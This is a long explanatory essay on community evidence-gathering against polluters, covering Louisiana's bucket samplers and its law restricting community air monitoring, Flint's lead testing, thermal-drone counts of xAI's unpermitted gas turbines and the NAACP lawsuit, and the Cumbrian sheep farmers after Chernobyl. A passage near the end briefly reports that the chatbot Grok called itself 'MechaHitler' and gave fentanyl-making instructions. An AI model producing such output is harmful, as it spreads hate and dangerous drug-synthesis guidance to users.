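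The sampler, known as a bucket, is a five-gallon plastic container with a bag of nonreactive plastic inside. A battery-powered hand vacuum pumps air out of the container, which draws outside air through a steel inlet into the bag over three to six minutes. That is short enough to catch a sudden release and long enough that small shifts in the wind don't spoil the sample. The resident then sends the bag to a commercial laboratory, which measures the chemicals in it. The parts for a bucket cost roughly a hundred dollars, but each analysis could cost several hundred, so residents had to choose when to sample. The Louisiana Bucket Brigade, a nonprofit that trained them, told people to take a sample when they would rate the smell at least seven out of ten.

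Every sixth day, state regulators used a pump to fill a steel canister at a constant rate for 24 hours, and the laboratory reported the average concentration of each chemical over that day. The state's air standards covered about 100 chemicals and set limits for either an eight-hour or an annual average. To check an eight-hour limit against a 24-hour sample, officials required the reading to be below a third of the limit, because all of the day's pollution might have arrived within a single eight-hour stretch, making the average for those hours three times the daily average.

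These choices reflect the usual scientific view that cancer results from long exposure, which is why regulators limit cancer-causing chemicals by their annual average. Residents agreed that constant low levels were dangerous, but they thought the bursts that came with accidents, flares and start-ups were harmful too. One elderly woman in nearby New Sarpy said the smell from a refinery had once been so strong that she put her head in the refrigerator to get a clean breath.

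### How a peak disappears in an average

Suppose a chemical has an annual limit of 10 micrograms per cubic meter of air, and that the air beside a plant normally contains 2. One night a valve fails, and for one hour the level rises to 5,000. These figures are invented, but the arithmetic would be the same for any others. A year has 8,760 hours, so the true annual average is

(8,759 × 2 + 1 × 5,000) ÷ 8,760 ≈ 2.6

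The air meets the standard easily, although for an hour people were breathing 500 times the limit. The reading also depends heavily on who was sampling and when:

| Measurement | Result (micrograms per cubic meter) |
|---|---|
| Bucket filled during the leak | 5,000 |
| 24-hour canister on the day of the leak | 210 |
| Average of the year's 61 canisters, if one ran that day | 5.4 |
| Average of the year's 61 canisters, if none ran that day | 2.0 |
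| True annual average | 2.6 |

With one canister every six days, the official record has a five-in-six chance of missing the leak. If a canister does catch it, the estimate is too high because that one day represents six. The plant passes either way, and it would take fifteen such hours in a year to push the true average over the limit.

If a resident said the air had reached 500 times the state standard, her measurement would be correct but her comparison would be faulty, because the standard applies to an annual average. An official could correctly reply that the air met the standard, but that wouldn't tell her how breathing the air during that hour had affected her lungs. Whether repeated peaks cause lasting harm is a medical question that can't be settled with a bucket or canister. Averages can hide faults in software too. A screening tool that classifies 95 percent of applicants correctly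 may still misclassify nearly everyone in a small group.

### How standards helped and hurt

Residents knew the official methods when they chose their own. The laboratory that analyzed their bags used TO-15, a federal reference method that regulators and companies also used for canisters. Regulators therefore rarely questioned the laboratory results, but they did question how the air got into the bag. Jim Hazlett, who ran toxic air monitoring for the Louisiana Department of Environmental Quality, said that in his agency's experience the bags were often contaminated before anyone used them. Other officials suggested that residents might have sampled too close to a cigarette or an idling car.

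The shared method made these doubts testable. In California, a regional laboratory of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had analyzed bucket samples and unused bags, and the EPA approved a quality plan for the buckets in one county. Activists elsewhere then described the bucket as "EPA-approved", which was an exaggeration. In Houston in 2002 and 2003, residents filled buckets and canisters side by side, and the results agreed only some of the time. Hazlett reasonably took this as support for his skepticism.

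Even so, regulators took the data seriously enough to act on them. In 1998 a sample from one Norco bucket contained high levels of methyl ethyl ketone, a solvent, and other chemicals. Environmental agencies took their own samples, confirmed the result and traced it to a leak at the Shell plant. Activists told Ottinger that regulators almost never acted when residents complained of a smell but had no measurements.

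The residents made no progress with their larger claim that the air was unhealthy to breathe. In 2000, New Sarpy residents announced that benzene, which causes cancer, had reached three and a half times the Louisiana standard. Hazlett told Ottinger that such headlines were untrue because a sample taken over a few minutes can't be compared with a limit on a long-term average. Activists knew about the mismatch but kept making the comparison because they thought short-term peaks should count, and the state had no standard for peaks that they could cite instead.

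Ottinger concludes that standards both helped and hindered the residents. Experts who would otherwise have ignored the residents listened because they had followed one standard, but officials could use another to dismiss their findings as irrelevant without having to show that they were wrong. Officials considered the bucket good for finding leaks but poor for judging air quality, which required long-term averages that only experts could afford to produce. She therefore urges activists to fight over how governments write standards. Louisiana could have chosen differently, since North Carolina set one-hour limits for chemicals that do their damage quickly. Whoever writes the standards for auditing AI systems will face similar choices about what to measure and over what period.

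The residents won what they had campaigned for in 2002, when Shell agreed to buy the homes of Diamond residents who wanted to leave. Their campaign also led to a multi-year study of Norco's air, funded by industry and supervised by government agencies, and the campaign may have contributed to the state's decision to take enforcement action against Shell. It is hard to say how much of this the buckets achieved, because residents had also protested for years and had support from the press and national environmental groups. The state continued to judge air quality by its long-term averages.

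### Matching the official test in Flint

Residents of Flint, Michigan, had an easier time because they could measure the same thing the regulators did. In April 2014 officials switched the city's water supply to the Flint River and did not add the chemicals that keep water from corroding pipes, so lead from the pipes began to dissolve into the water. Early in 2015 the city tested the tap of LeeAnne Walters, whose children had developed rashes, and found 104 parts per billion of lead, compared with the federal action level of 15. Walters taught herself how water treatment works and contacted an EPA specialist, and then Marc Edwards, an engineer at Virginia Tech who had investigated lead in the water of Washington, DC.

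The federal limit applies to the 90th percentile of a utility's samples, the level that nine-tenths of them do not exceed, rather than to each home. Flint's official round in the first half of 2015 had 71 samples. State officials had the city leave out two high ones, including one from Walters's house. With so few samples, this was enough to lower the 90th percentile from above the limit to a passing 11.

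In August 2015 the Virginia Tech team sent 300 sampling kits to Flint. Residents handed them out, explained how to use them and collected the bottles. Each household filled one bottle after the water had sat in the pipes for at least six hours, a second bottle after letting the tap run for 45 seconds, and a third after two minutes. The first bottle followed the federal procedure, and the other two helped identify where in the plumbing the lead was coming from. By September the team had results from 252 homes. The 90th percentile lead level was 25 parts per billion.

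The households had volunteered, so they were not a random sample of the city. But federal rules required the city to test the homes most likely to have lead pipes, and the volunteers had not been selected for this, so if anything their water should have contained less lead than the city's samples. A state spokesman dismissed the Virginia Tech team as people who found lead wherever they went. Later that month a local pediatrician, Mona Hanna-Attisha, reported that the share of young children with high levels of lead in their blood had doubled since the switch, from 2.4 to 4.9 percent. The state first disputed her figures and then confirmed them, and in October the city went back to its old supply.

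Officials in Flint could not say that the residents had measured the wrong thing, so they attacked the people who had done the measuring. That weaker defense failed within weeks. The residents' water samples probably would not have been enough without a university laboratory to analyze them and a doctor with access to blood tests.

### Louisiana's law on community monitoring

Since the Norco campaign, air sensors have become much cheaper and easier to use. Some fit in the palm of a hand and send their readings to a public map every minute. In 2022 the EPA awarded several Louisiana organizations grants for community air monitoring. According to the Environmental Law Institute's *Louisiana's Law Targets Community Air Monitoring* (2024), the grants worried companies that expected people to use the data against them. In 2024 the state passed the Community Air Monitoring Reliability Act. Ames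 Alexander's investigation for the newsroom Floodlight, *Louisiana communities are left in the dark on toxic air* (2026), found that a lawyer for the Louisiana Chemical Association, the industry's trade group, had acknowledged at a state senate hearing that the association helped draft the act.

Six community groups have challenged the Act in federal court, and RISE St. James' *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025) describes its provisions. A group that monitors the air to allege a violation of clean air laws must use the methods the EPA designates for official monitors. Any analysis must follow EPA-approved methods, and unless a state-approved laboratory does it, the group must attach a "quality assurance certification", which the Act does not define. Any release of data must include "clear explanations" of how to interpret the data and how uncertain they are. The Act also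 bars the state from using data that break these rules in enforcement cases, and bars anyone else from using them to allege a violation.

The Act's rules do not apply to the state's environmental department or to the owners and operators of industrial facilities, who may collect and publish air data for any purpose. According to the complaint, the department runs mobile laboratories with instruments the EPA has not approved and posts online air quality ratings that it describes as not validated. The requirement to use EPA methods also depends on what a group wants to report. A group may use a cheap sensor to report clean air but not to report a violation.

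A group that breaks the rules risks a civil penalty of up to $32,500 a day, and a further $1 million if it acted knowingly. Private parties can also sue to enforce the Act.

Compliance is expensive. The complaint cites the state's 2025 estimate that each official monitoring site would cost $791,000, plus $150,000 to $200,000 a year to run. *Community-Led Pollution Monitoring Faces Legal Hurdles* (Plunk, 2026) cites a former EPA official who put the cost of the required monitors at around $500,000. Alexander gives a typical price in the tens of thousands. The figures probably differ because some cover a single instrument and others a whole station. One group told Elise Plunk, a reporter in Baton Rouge, that it planned to spend about $20,000 on equipment and that an official monitor would cost more than its annual budget.

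### What the groups stopped doing

Kimbrelle Kyereh had been taking air samples in her yard in St. Rose, a few hundred feet from chemical storage tanks, but stopped after the law passed. "I shut my mouth like they wanted me to," she told Alexander. In the town of Sulphur, Micah Six Eight Mission still collects data, but it no longer posts its readings on Facebook or flies the colored flags that told neighbors how clean the air was. The Descendants Project dropped its plan to show live readings in a museum it runs in a former plantation building. Concerned Citizens of St. John no longer presents its results at community meetings.

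When the groups sued in May 2025, they feared these penalties even though there was no known case of the state seeking them, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Louisiana stifles community air monitoring with threat of million-dollar fines*. Some monitoring has continued in public. The Louisiana Environmental Action Network recently put readings from four sites on a website, using sensors that fall short of the Act's standard for enforcement. *America's air monitors are disappearing. So is your power to expose polluters* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the network had planned to monitor 27 communities but reached only four before the Trump administration canceled its grant. The head of the chemical association responded to the readings by saying that the association was reviewing the data and hoped to work with the network on any problem whose source it could verify. A small group without a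 lawyer still has good reason to be more cautious than a large one.

### The argument over what counts as evidence

Louisiana defends the Act as a rule of evidence. The state argues that the Act governs only how the state uses certain community data in its own enforcement proceedings, and that residents remain free to collect readings, publish them and criticize anyone they like. Bloomberg Law's *Louisiana Defends Law Limiting Community Air Pollution Monitors* (2025) describes an October brief in which the state argued that it may decide what air quality evidence is admissible. The chemical association makes a similar argument.

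The groups' lawyers respond in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum in Support of Their Combined Motion for Summary Judgment* (Bookbinder, Harrod and colleagues, 2025) that only one of the four disputed provisions mentions enforcement proceedings. The rule about "clear explanations" covers any release of data. They also quote a February 2025 report in which the environmental department itself described the Act as setting standards for what monitoring groups tell the public. The groups have the better argument on the scope of the Act. The Environmental Law Institute reads the Act a little more generously, as probably allowing people to publish data for general information, but agrees that publicly accusing a company might violate it.

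One argument for excluding this evidence is that cheap sensors are less accurate than official monitors, and the contaminated bags in Norco show that a sampling method can mislead people who use it in good faith. A lawyer for Ohio's Chamber of Commerce, defending a similar law there, told Alexander that nobody wants a speeding ticket from an uncalibrated speed gun. But courts already have procedures for excluding unreliable scientific evidence, and the Environmental Law Institute notes that the bill's supporters cited no case in which anyone had misused community data. EPA rules allow any "credible evidence" in enforcement, and the agency warned Louisiana before the vote that the bill appeared to conflict with those rules.

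Events in West Virginia also cast doubt on whether accuracy was the only motive. Legislators there drafted a compromise that would have let regulators consider community data if the monitors met their manufacturers' standards. Industry could fairly have objected that these standards were too lax because they are not the EPA's. But an official at the chemical company Chemours objected in an email that the draft "essentially codifies what we are trying to prevent". The bill failed, as did later versions. Kentucky and Ohio have passed laws like Louisiana's.

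The Louisiana ban may do the most harm before a case ever reaches court. In Norco in 1998, a bucket sample gave regulators a reason to bring better instruments, which found the leak, and nobody had to accept the sample itself as proof. The institute thinks the ban is broad enough that it might stop the state from treating community data even as a reason to investigate. The Louisiana Act also affects citizen suits, which are lawsuits that a statute lets private people or groups bring to enforce a public law. The federal Clean Air Act allows these suits, but a group must first give the EPA and the state 60 days' notice of the alleged violation. Under the groups' reading of the Louisiana Act, they could be penalized for including their own sensor data in that notice.

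The six groups argue that the Act violates their rights to free speech and to petition the government, and that it conflicts with federal law. They say they have legal standing because the threat of penalties has already made them censor themselves, which federal courts can treat as an injury in free speech cases. Public Citizen, one of the organizations representing the groups, listed no ruling on its page *Rise St. James v. Burdette* as of December 2025. In September 2026, Alexander still described the Act as in force.

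### A public network in Chicago

Chicago has done nearly the opposite. In 2025 its health department began running Open Air Chicago, a network of more than 270 low-cost sensors that measure fine particles and nitrogen dioxide across the city. These sensors are not official-grade monitors either. The department publishes the readings, so residents can compare neighborhoods without buying equipment, and a company that disputes a reading has to take it up with the city. A network like this could also help people near new sources of pollution, such as AI data centers, establish what the air was like beforehand.

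However, residents depend on the government to keep the sensors running and to put them in the right places. A temporary state monitor in New Orleans recorded high levels of particles across the river from an asphalt terminal that had drawn hundreds of complaints. Louisiana regulators shut the monitor down in 2022, and the EPA urged them the following year to set up a permanent one, according to Alexander's report on Louisiana. After the state removed its monitor, the local group JOIN for Clean Air, now one of the six plaintiffs, began taking its own measurements.

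## Are the same methods working against AI data centers?

AI companies now run industrial sites near where people live. They train and run large models in data centers, buildings full of computers that can use as much electricity as a city. When the local grid can't supply that electricity soon enough, some companies generate it on site by burning natural gas. The best-documented dispute over this practice involves xAI, the Elon Musk company that makes the chatbot Grok. SpaceX acquired xAI in 2026, and it appears as SpaceXAI in later coverage.

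In June 2024 the Memphis chamber of commerce made a surprise announcement that xAI would build a supercomputer in the city (Fortune, 2025). The company put the machine, Colossus, in a vacant factory a few miles from Boxtown, a mostly Black neighborhood that has lived with heavy industry for decades. TIME's *We Are the Last of the Forgotten* (August 2025) reports that xAI signed nondisclosure agreements with key local parties, including the city's utility, and that one city council member learned of the project from the news. The utility could offer 50 megawatts, about a third of what xAI wanted. To make up the difference, the company used 35 temporary gas turbines with a combined capacity of 421 megawatts, without air permits.

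### What a gas turbine emits

A gas turbine works like a jet engine. It compresses air, burns gas in it and uses the hot exhaust to spin a generator. The heat makes nitrogen and oxygen from the air combine into nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs, worsen asthma and help form ozone, the main ingredient of smog. The exhaust also contains carbon monoxide, fine particles and formaldehyde, which causes cancer. Operators can fit equipment that removes much of this pollution, but *How come I can't breathe?* (Wittenberg, 2025) reported that none of the 35 Memphis turbines had the controls that federal rules typically require. The company said in April 2025 that it would replace the turbines with cleaner models.

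Regulators classify a plant by its potential emissions, roughly what it would release if it ran at full capacity all year. Calculating this requires no air sampling, only multiplying each turbine's emission rate, which the manufacturer supplies, by the number of turbines and the hours in a year. For the 35 turbines in Memphis, TIME gave a range of 1,200 to 2,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, more than the city's airport emits. For 27 turbines that xAI later installed in Mississippi, the lawyers suing the company estimated more than 1,700 tons, or about 63 tons each. Someone who has identified the turbine model mainly needs to find out how many turbines there are.

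### Counting turbines from the air

In early 2025 xAI applied for a permit to run 15 permanent turbines in Memphis. Scientific American's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* reports that the Southern Environmental Law Center, a nonprofit legal group, then flew over the site twice and found 35 temporary ones. Mayor Paul Young said these were only a backup and only 15 were in use, but thermal images taken for environmental groups showed heat coming from 33 of them.

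A thermal camera records infrared radiation, and hotter objects give off more of it. A running turbine's exhaust is several hundred degrees, so its stack looks bright in the image, while the stack of a turbine that has been off for some time is about as warm as the surrounding air. A thermal image therefore shows which of the turbines counted in an ordinary aerial photograph are hot.

Journalists used the same technique on xAI's second data center, Colossus 2. It is in the Whitehaven neighborhood of Memphis, but its power comes from a site just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where xAI had parked 27 turbines by January 2026. On January 15, the EPA repeated its longstanding position that such turbines need permits. Nearly two weeks later, the newsroom Floodlight flew a thermal drone over the site and found 15 unpermitted turbines running, as it reported in *A different set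 of rules*. A former head of air enforcement at the EPA reviewed the images and said they showed a violation of the law. State records obtained by Floodlight showed that xAI had used 18 of the 27 turbines since at least November.

An image doesn't measure what comes out of the stack. It also captures only one moment, so a company could reply that it was testing a backup generator that day. In Southaven, the records helped rule that out. Public records later showed a larger discrepancy. *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that emails from regulators revealed 59 turbines at the site. Mississippi's environmental department counted 46 in May, 60 in June and 69 by July.

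In Norco, residents took the samples themselves. In Memphis and Southaven, lawyers and reporters with access to aircraft, drones and public records produced the most damaging evidence, and specialists interpreted it for them. Residents there had complained about the smell and noise for months and filled the public hearings.

### What the air measurements found

At TIME's request, Joshua Fu and Zhixu Sun of the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, compared satellite readings of nitrogen dioxide, one of the nitrogen oxides, from before and after June 2024. After they adjusted for the weather, the average was 3 percent higher in the later period. Peak levels rose by 79 percent immediately around the data center and by 9 percent in Boxtown.

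The average can rise slightly while the peak rises a lot, just as a brief leak barely changes an annual figure. Sun argued that the peaks are more relevant to health because high concentrations do more harm. However, a peak is based on very few readings, so it is less stable than an average. Satellites also measure the gas through a whole column of air, which is only a rough guide to what people breathe at street level.

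The researchers thought the increase probably reflected both xAI's site and heavier use of the nearby Allen gas plant, and they noted that traffic might have contributed. Some of Allen's extra output may itself have been for xAI, since the plant's owner, the federal Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), had allocated the company 150 megawatts. The satellite data are decent evidence that pollution near the site got worse after xAI arrived, but they don't show how much of the increase came from the turbines or whether it caused anyone's asthma attack. A South Memphis doctor told TIME that the turbines were "leading to a public health crisis", a much stronger claim than the data can support.

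xAI did not respond to TIME. Bobby White of the chamber of commerce, whose biggest investor is xAI, said there was no evidence that the company had broken the law. The city commissioned its own study, which found the air safe, but the study took readings at only three places over two 12-hour periods and did not measure ozone. The county health department said temporary turbines were the EPA's responsibility, and the EPA said it was working with the health department.

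The best scientific evidence on xAI's side came from Chunrong Jia, a professor of environmental health at the University of Memphis, who modeled how the turbines' emissions would spread and found no threat to local air quality. The estimated increase in fine particles was about 1 percent, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Air quality analysis reveals minimal changes after xAI data center opens*, though the area was already above the national limit. Satellite readings of fine particles also showed no significant change, and two days of sampling by an independent laboratory roughly matched the model.

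Jia's result is compatible with TIME's. His mainly concerns fine particles, while TIME's concerns nitrogen dioxide, and a 3 percent rise in average nitrogen dioxide could still leave it well below the national standard, as his model predicted. But the model used emission figures that xAI had reported, so it could not show whether the company was emitting more than it said. The Daily Memphian's headline, *Professor says xAI turbines don't affect air quality if company's claims are true*, states this condition fairly.

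### Monitors that residents own

Taylor Logsdon, who lives near the Southaven turbines with her husband and children, put two air monitors outside her front door and a third on top of her camper. Over four months, fine particles around the house exceeded the EPA's daily health standard about a third of the time, according to a preliminary analysis described by Scientific American. She could not tell from the monitors how much of the pollution came from the power plant. In July 2025, a community group in Memphis announced a $250,000 study that would use nine monitors.

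Residents can more easily work out where pollution comes from if someone starts measuring before a plant opens. Suppose a monitor beside a new plant averaged 9 micrograms of fine particles per cubic meter before the opening and 12 afterward, while a monitor some miles upwind went from 9 to 11. Pollution rose by 2 micrograms across the region, so the plant likely added the other 1. With only the later readings, a resident would know that the air by the plant was 1 microgram worse than the air upwind, but not whether that gap existed before the plant opened.

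Residents of Licking County, Ohio, are collecting early readings of this kind. The county is getting data centers, gas power plants and semiconductor factories, and volunteers had air monitors running in 2025, before Intel's chip plants there had opened. *Licking County Is Changing*, by the volunteers' group, Community Air Monitoring, describes brick-sized monitors that hang on houses, schools, fire stations and nursing homes. They continuously measure fine particles, nitrogen oxides, vapors from solvents and fuels, and the weather. The readings are public, and donations pay for the equipment, so no company or agency can shut the network down by withdrawing support. However, Ohio is one of the states that followed Louisiana in restricting the use of community air data, which may keep these readings out of enforcement cases.

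### Whether the turbines needed permits

The dispute in Southaven depended on whether the turbines were legally portable. The Clean Air Act requires a permit before anyone builds or operates a major source of pollution, and the permit can require the best available pollution controls. Mississippi's regulator considered the turbines portable because they sat on trailers, and let each one run for up to 12 months without a permit. "So are they unpermitted? Yeah, but they're not illegal," a Southaven alderman told Scientific American. The EPA had written in January that exempting such machines could leave them with no emission standards, but the state replied that this did not change its own rules.

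The lawyers opposing xAI argued that dozens of turbines feeding one data center are a single power plant. Gizmodo reported that they also pointed to a federal definition under which a turbine on a trailer can still count as stationary. They could support this case with a turbine count, the manufacturers' figures and the text of the law. They did not have to prove that the air had gotten worse or that anyone had fallen ill, which the families in Woburn had struggled to do. A law like Louisiana's would probably not have stopped them, since it restricts air readings and their case relied on a turbine count.

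### The NAACP's suit

In April 2026, the NAACP, a civil rights organization, filed a citizen suit under the Clean Air Act against xAI and a subsidiary, with lawyers from SELC and Earthjustice, another nonprofit legal group. According to Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn't Harm Our Communities*, the NAACP wants the court to stop the unpermitted turbines, require the best available controls and impose a penalty for every day of violation. In May it also asked for a preliminary injunction, which would halt the turbines while the case continued. The court scheduled a hearing for August 24 and then postponed it, according to the investor site Webull.

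In its motion to dismiss, xAI argued that the turbines were mobile and therefore exempt, and that the NAACP could not sue on its members' behalf. It also argued that citizen suits are unconstitutional because only the executive branch may enforce federal law, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk's xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). If a court accepted that last argument, neighbors of any polluter could lose the right to sue when regulators decline to act.

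The Justice Department took xAI's side in June and asked the court to end the case. It said that cutting off power to Colossus 2 would threaten national security, and a Pentagon official declared that Grok was one of only four proprietary frontier models able to support national security work. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the department also claimed the legal authority to have the suit dismissed, relying on a 2023 Supreme Court decision about a different statute, one that lets private people sue over fraud against the government. The plaintiffs replied that the wording of that statute was materially different from that of the Clean Air Act.

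On October 19, Judge Debra Brown rejected the government's request to dismiss the suit. She let the government join the case but found no reasonable reading of the Clean Air Act that would allow it to dismiss a citizen suit on its own authority, according to Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026). She wrote that Congress meant individuals to be able to sue even when governments decline to enforce the law, according to Planetizen's *Trump does not have free reign to dismiss Clean Air Act violations* (2026).

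On October 30 she also denied xAI's motion to dismiss. According to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026), she found that the NAACP has legal standing under the statute and that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's plan for meeting federal air standards. She also found that citizen suits do not take over the government's executive power, because the plaintiffs sue in their own name over harm to themselves. She has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law, but her finding on mobile sources removes the company's main explanation for having no permits.

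### What the pressure has achieved

The results so far are mixed. In Memphis, the county approved the 15 permanent turbines in July 2025, after SELC threatened to sue, and said they would have state-of-the-art emission controls. The temporary turbines were removed. According to an SELC attorney, this happened at about the time similar machines began appearing in Mississippi. If they were the same ones, part of the problem had moved from Memphis to Southaven.

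In Southaven, the number of turbines more than doubled in the first seven months of 2026, and the NAACP's lawyers now estimate that the site could emit more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. On July 30, just before the first turbines reached their 12-month limit, the state agreed to let 13 of them run until the end of the year. The agreement also requires the company to remove all 69 turbines in stages by July 2027. The company had shut off 11 by the end of August, according to SuperTalk Mississippi's *SpaceXAI shuts off 11 temporary turbines powering Southaven data center* (2026). It is unclear how much the lawsuit contributed to this, because xAI was already planning a permanent plant.

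That plant will have 41 turbines, and the state has given it a permit. More than 300 people came to the public hearing and every speaker opposed the plant, but local news reported that nobody from the permit board attended. Still, a permitted plant should be much cleaner than the temporary turbines. In its application, xAI estimated that the plant would emit a little over 1,300 tons of health-harming pollutants a year in total, about a quarter of the lawyers' estimate for nitrogen oxides alone from the temporary turbines. Environmental groups are challenging the permit, and in the fall Musk announced two more data centers for Southaven (Harress, 2026, *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven*).

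Memphis officials can still dismiss an informed outsider. xAI had promised the city a plant to recycle wastewater for cooling its computers, but paused construction partway through. Sarah Houston, who runs a local group that protects the city's aquifer, told the city council that the plant needed another $100 million and that nothing bound xAI to finish it. The city attorney called her presentation "cute" and said the city should get its information from lawyers instead of advocates. Houston was right, but the attorney addressed her point only after further questioning, conceding that Memphis was relying on "goodwill and corporate partnership".

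### Permits without public notice in Texas

Outsiders can object to a permit only if they hear about it in time. Omaira Garcia, who has a small ranch in Abilene, Texas, learned about OpenAI's Stargate data center next door only after construction began in 2024. Its 360-megawatt gas plant is about 500 yards from her house. A major source of pollution ordinarily needs a major air permit, which involves an environmental review and consultation with the community. *This permit, common for dry cleaners* (Simon, 2026) found that Texas has let some data centers start with minor permits, which regulators approve quickly and often without telling the public.

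Floodlight also took a thermal image at Abilene, which showed one of the site's ten turbines running. But the image could not serve the same purpose as in Southaven, because these turbines had a permit. Garcia would have needed a hearing before construction, when regulators could still have asked for a different site or stricter controls. The data center's developer, Crusoe, told Floodlight the project was helping pay for fire trucks, school expansions and road improvements in the city.

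### Why a power plant is easier to check than a model

Neighbors and their allies made progress against xAI because a power plant is hard to hide. The turbines stand outdoors, where people could count the stacks without the company's cooperation, and they give off heat when they run. Scientists have studied the turbines' pollutants for decades, and the law already limits those pollutants and lets private groups sue.

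The same evidence can't be used to judge how the company's AI treats people. In July 2025, while the turbines were running in Memphis, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and gave TIME instructions for making fentanyl. A thermal camera could not have detected either response, and a fully permitted power plant would not have prevented them. The turbines also don't serve only Grok, since SpaceX disclosed in May 2026 that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month to use part of the two Colossus sites. A tenant or job applicant whom a model has treated unfairly has nothing comparable to a smokestack to photograph, and the owner's secrecy limits how far outsiders can test the model.

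## Why can non-experts catch errors that experts miss, and when are they wrong?

People who dispute an AI system's decision often have to rely on what they know from experience. The best-known study of how far such knowledge reaches is the sociologist Brian Wynne's *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992). It draws on interviews with hill sheep farmers in Cumbria, in northwest England, about how government scientists treated them after the Chernobyl nuclear accident.

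### What the scientists assumed about the soil

In early May 1986, thunderstorms washed radioactive cesium from the Chernobyl cloud onto British hills. Officials said there was no risk to health. On June 20, the government banned farmers in parts of Cumbria and Wales from moving or slaughtering sheep for three weeks.

Nisbet (2026), in *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*, explains why officials thought three weeks would be enough. Lambs excrete cesium quickly, so the concentration in their meat halves about every 12 days. Samples of Cumbrian lamb had contained 1,500 becquerels per kilogram (a becquerel is one radioactive decay per second), and the limit was 1,000. After 21 days, a lamb that started at 1,500 would be down to

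1,500 × (1/2)^(21/12) ≈ 450

This is well under the limit, but the sum only works if the lamb takes in no more cesium.

The scientists expected the soil to trap the cesium because they had studied lowland clay soils, which bind cesium so that plant roots can't absorb it. But the hills have acid, peaty soil, where cesium stays chemically mobile, so it kept passing into the grass and then into the lambs. In July the government extended the ban indefinitely. At their widest, the restrictions covered about 9,000 farms and more than 4 million sheep across the UK, and the last ended only in June 2012.

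The farmers did not catch this error, although people sometimes say they did. They had no special knowledge of how cesium behaves in peat. Some ecologists told Wynne that they had known and had warned the government, but that its advisers, who thought mainly in terms of physics, ignored them.

### What the farmers knew

The farmers caught errors about farming. Scientists advised them to keep their lambs longer on the cleaner grass in the valleys, until their cesium levels fell. Hill farms have very little valley grass, and one farmer said a full flock would reduce it to "a desert in days". Another recalled an official who suggested feeding the sheep straw, which he had never known a sheep to eat. Some farmers waited as advised, found that the levels had not fallen, and lost their compensation because they had missed the deadline for selling.

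The farmers also saw a flaw in an experiment. Scientists wanted to know whether bentonite, a mineral that binds cesium, would keep cesium out of the sheep. They spread different amounts of bentonite on several hillside plots, fenced some sheep into each and tested them at intervals. The farmers warned that these sheep were used to roaming open hills and would lose condition if fenced in, which would ruin the results. The scientists went ahead anyway, and later quietly abandoned the experiment for the reason the farmers had given.

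The farmers had a weaker case about where the cesium came from. Many blamed Sellafield, a nearby nuclear plant with a history of accidents and secrecy. Scientists answered that the plant was not the source, because the ratio of the cesium's two forms matched Chernobyl fallout. One form decays much faster than the other, so older contamination contains relatively little of the fast-decaying form. The ratio of slow to fast was about two to one in Chernobyl fallout and about ten to one in material from Sellafield. The scientists later acknowledged that only about half the cesium had come from Chernobyl, and that the rest came from sources including old weapons tests and a 1957 fire at the Sellafield site.

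Farmers who blamed Sellafield alone were therefore wrong, and so were the scientists who cleared it completely. When Wynne asked farmers why they doubted the scientists, many talked about the secrecy that had surrounded the fire. That secrecy was a good reason to ask for more data, but it was not evidence of what was in the soil. The farmers did ask for readings taken on the hills before 1986, which the ministry could not supply.

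Relations improved over the years, according to Nisbet, a radiation scientist who worked on later talks with the farmers. Farmers helped the monitoring teams and discussed the results with them. The farmers came to trust a local research institute whose scientists admitted what they didn't know, though they never regained trust in central government. The restrictions ended after officials stopped applying a fixed limit to the meat and instead estimated the radiation dose to people who ate a lot of it. That dose averaged less than a tenth of the usual benchmark.

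### Who counts as an expert

In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, the sociologists Collins and Evans (2002) used the Cumbrian case to build a general theory of expertise. They define interactional expertise as enough command of a field's language to discuss it with specialists, without being able to do their work. Contributory expertise is the ability to do that work and add to the field. They drew the distinction from their own jobs, in which a sociologist who studies physicists may learn to discuss experiments with them without ever being able to run one.

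By this account, the farmers had contributory expertise in hill sheep but lacked the language to press their case with scientists. Only one side needs to understand the other, so the scientists could have solved the problem by learning from the farmers. The scientists were reluctant to do so, and Collins and Evans suggest that the farmers therefore needed a translator, such as a scientist from an environmental group. The AIDS activists didn't need one because they had learned the scientists' language themselves.

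Collins and Evans reject the phrase "lay expertise" because a layperson is by definition not an expert, and call people like the farmers "experience-based experts". Their larger worry is that sociologists had not said where public participation in technical decisions should stop. For thirty years sociologists had been showing that scientific conclusions depend partly on social judgments, and many had argued that the public should therefore take part in these decisions. Collins and Evans argue that anyone affected by a decision has a political right to a say in it, but only people with relevant experience, certified or not, can claim a hearing on the technical part. They imagine London financiers buying the Cumbrian farms and keeping the farmers on as managers. The sale would transfer much of the political right to the financiers, but not the farmers' knowledge of the sheep.

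Under this theory, the public should sometimes be less involved. In 1984 Britain's electricity board crashed a train into a flask used to carry spent nuclear fuel, in front of spectators and television cameras. The flask survived, and the board's chairman said that anyone still unconvinced would never be convinced. Other specialists noticed that the wagon carrying the flask had no wheels and that the rails ended at the point of impact. Wheels could have dug into the ground and made the impact worse, and a rail could have pierced the flask. The spectators had no way of knowing that these details mattered.

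Wynne's *Seasick on the Third Wave?* and *Breaking the Waves in Science Studies*, by Sheila Jasanoff, a Harvard scholar of science and policy, were both published as replies in 2003. In *Elephants in the rooms where publics encounter "science"?* (2008), Wynne again objects that Collins and Evans assume the public and the experts disagree about facts, such as the size of a risk, when they often disagree about which question to ask. He argues that officials who treat a new technology only as a question of risk have already decided whose concerns count, and that they present this decision as science. In *No Funeral Bells* (2020), Jasanoff similarly argues that the facts used in policy rest on earlier choices about what matters, so governments should have to explain who produced those facts, whose concerns prompted them, and what opportunity there was for debate.

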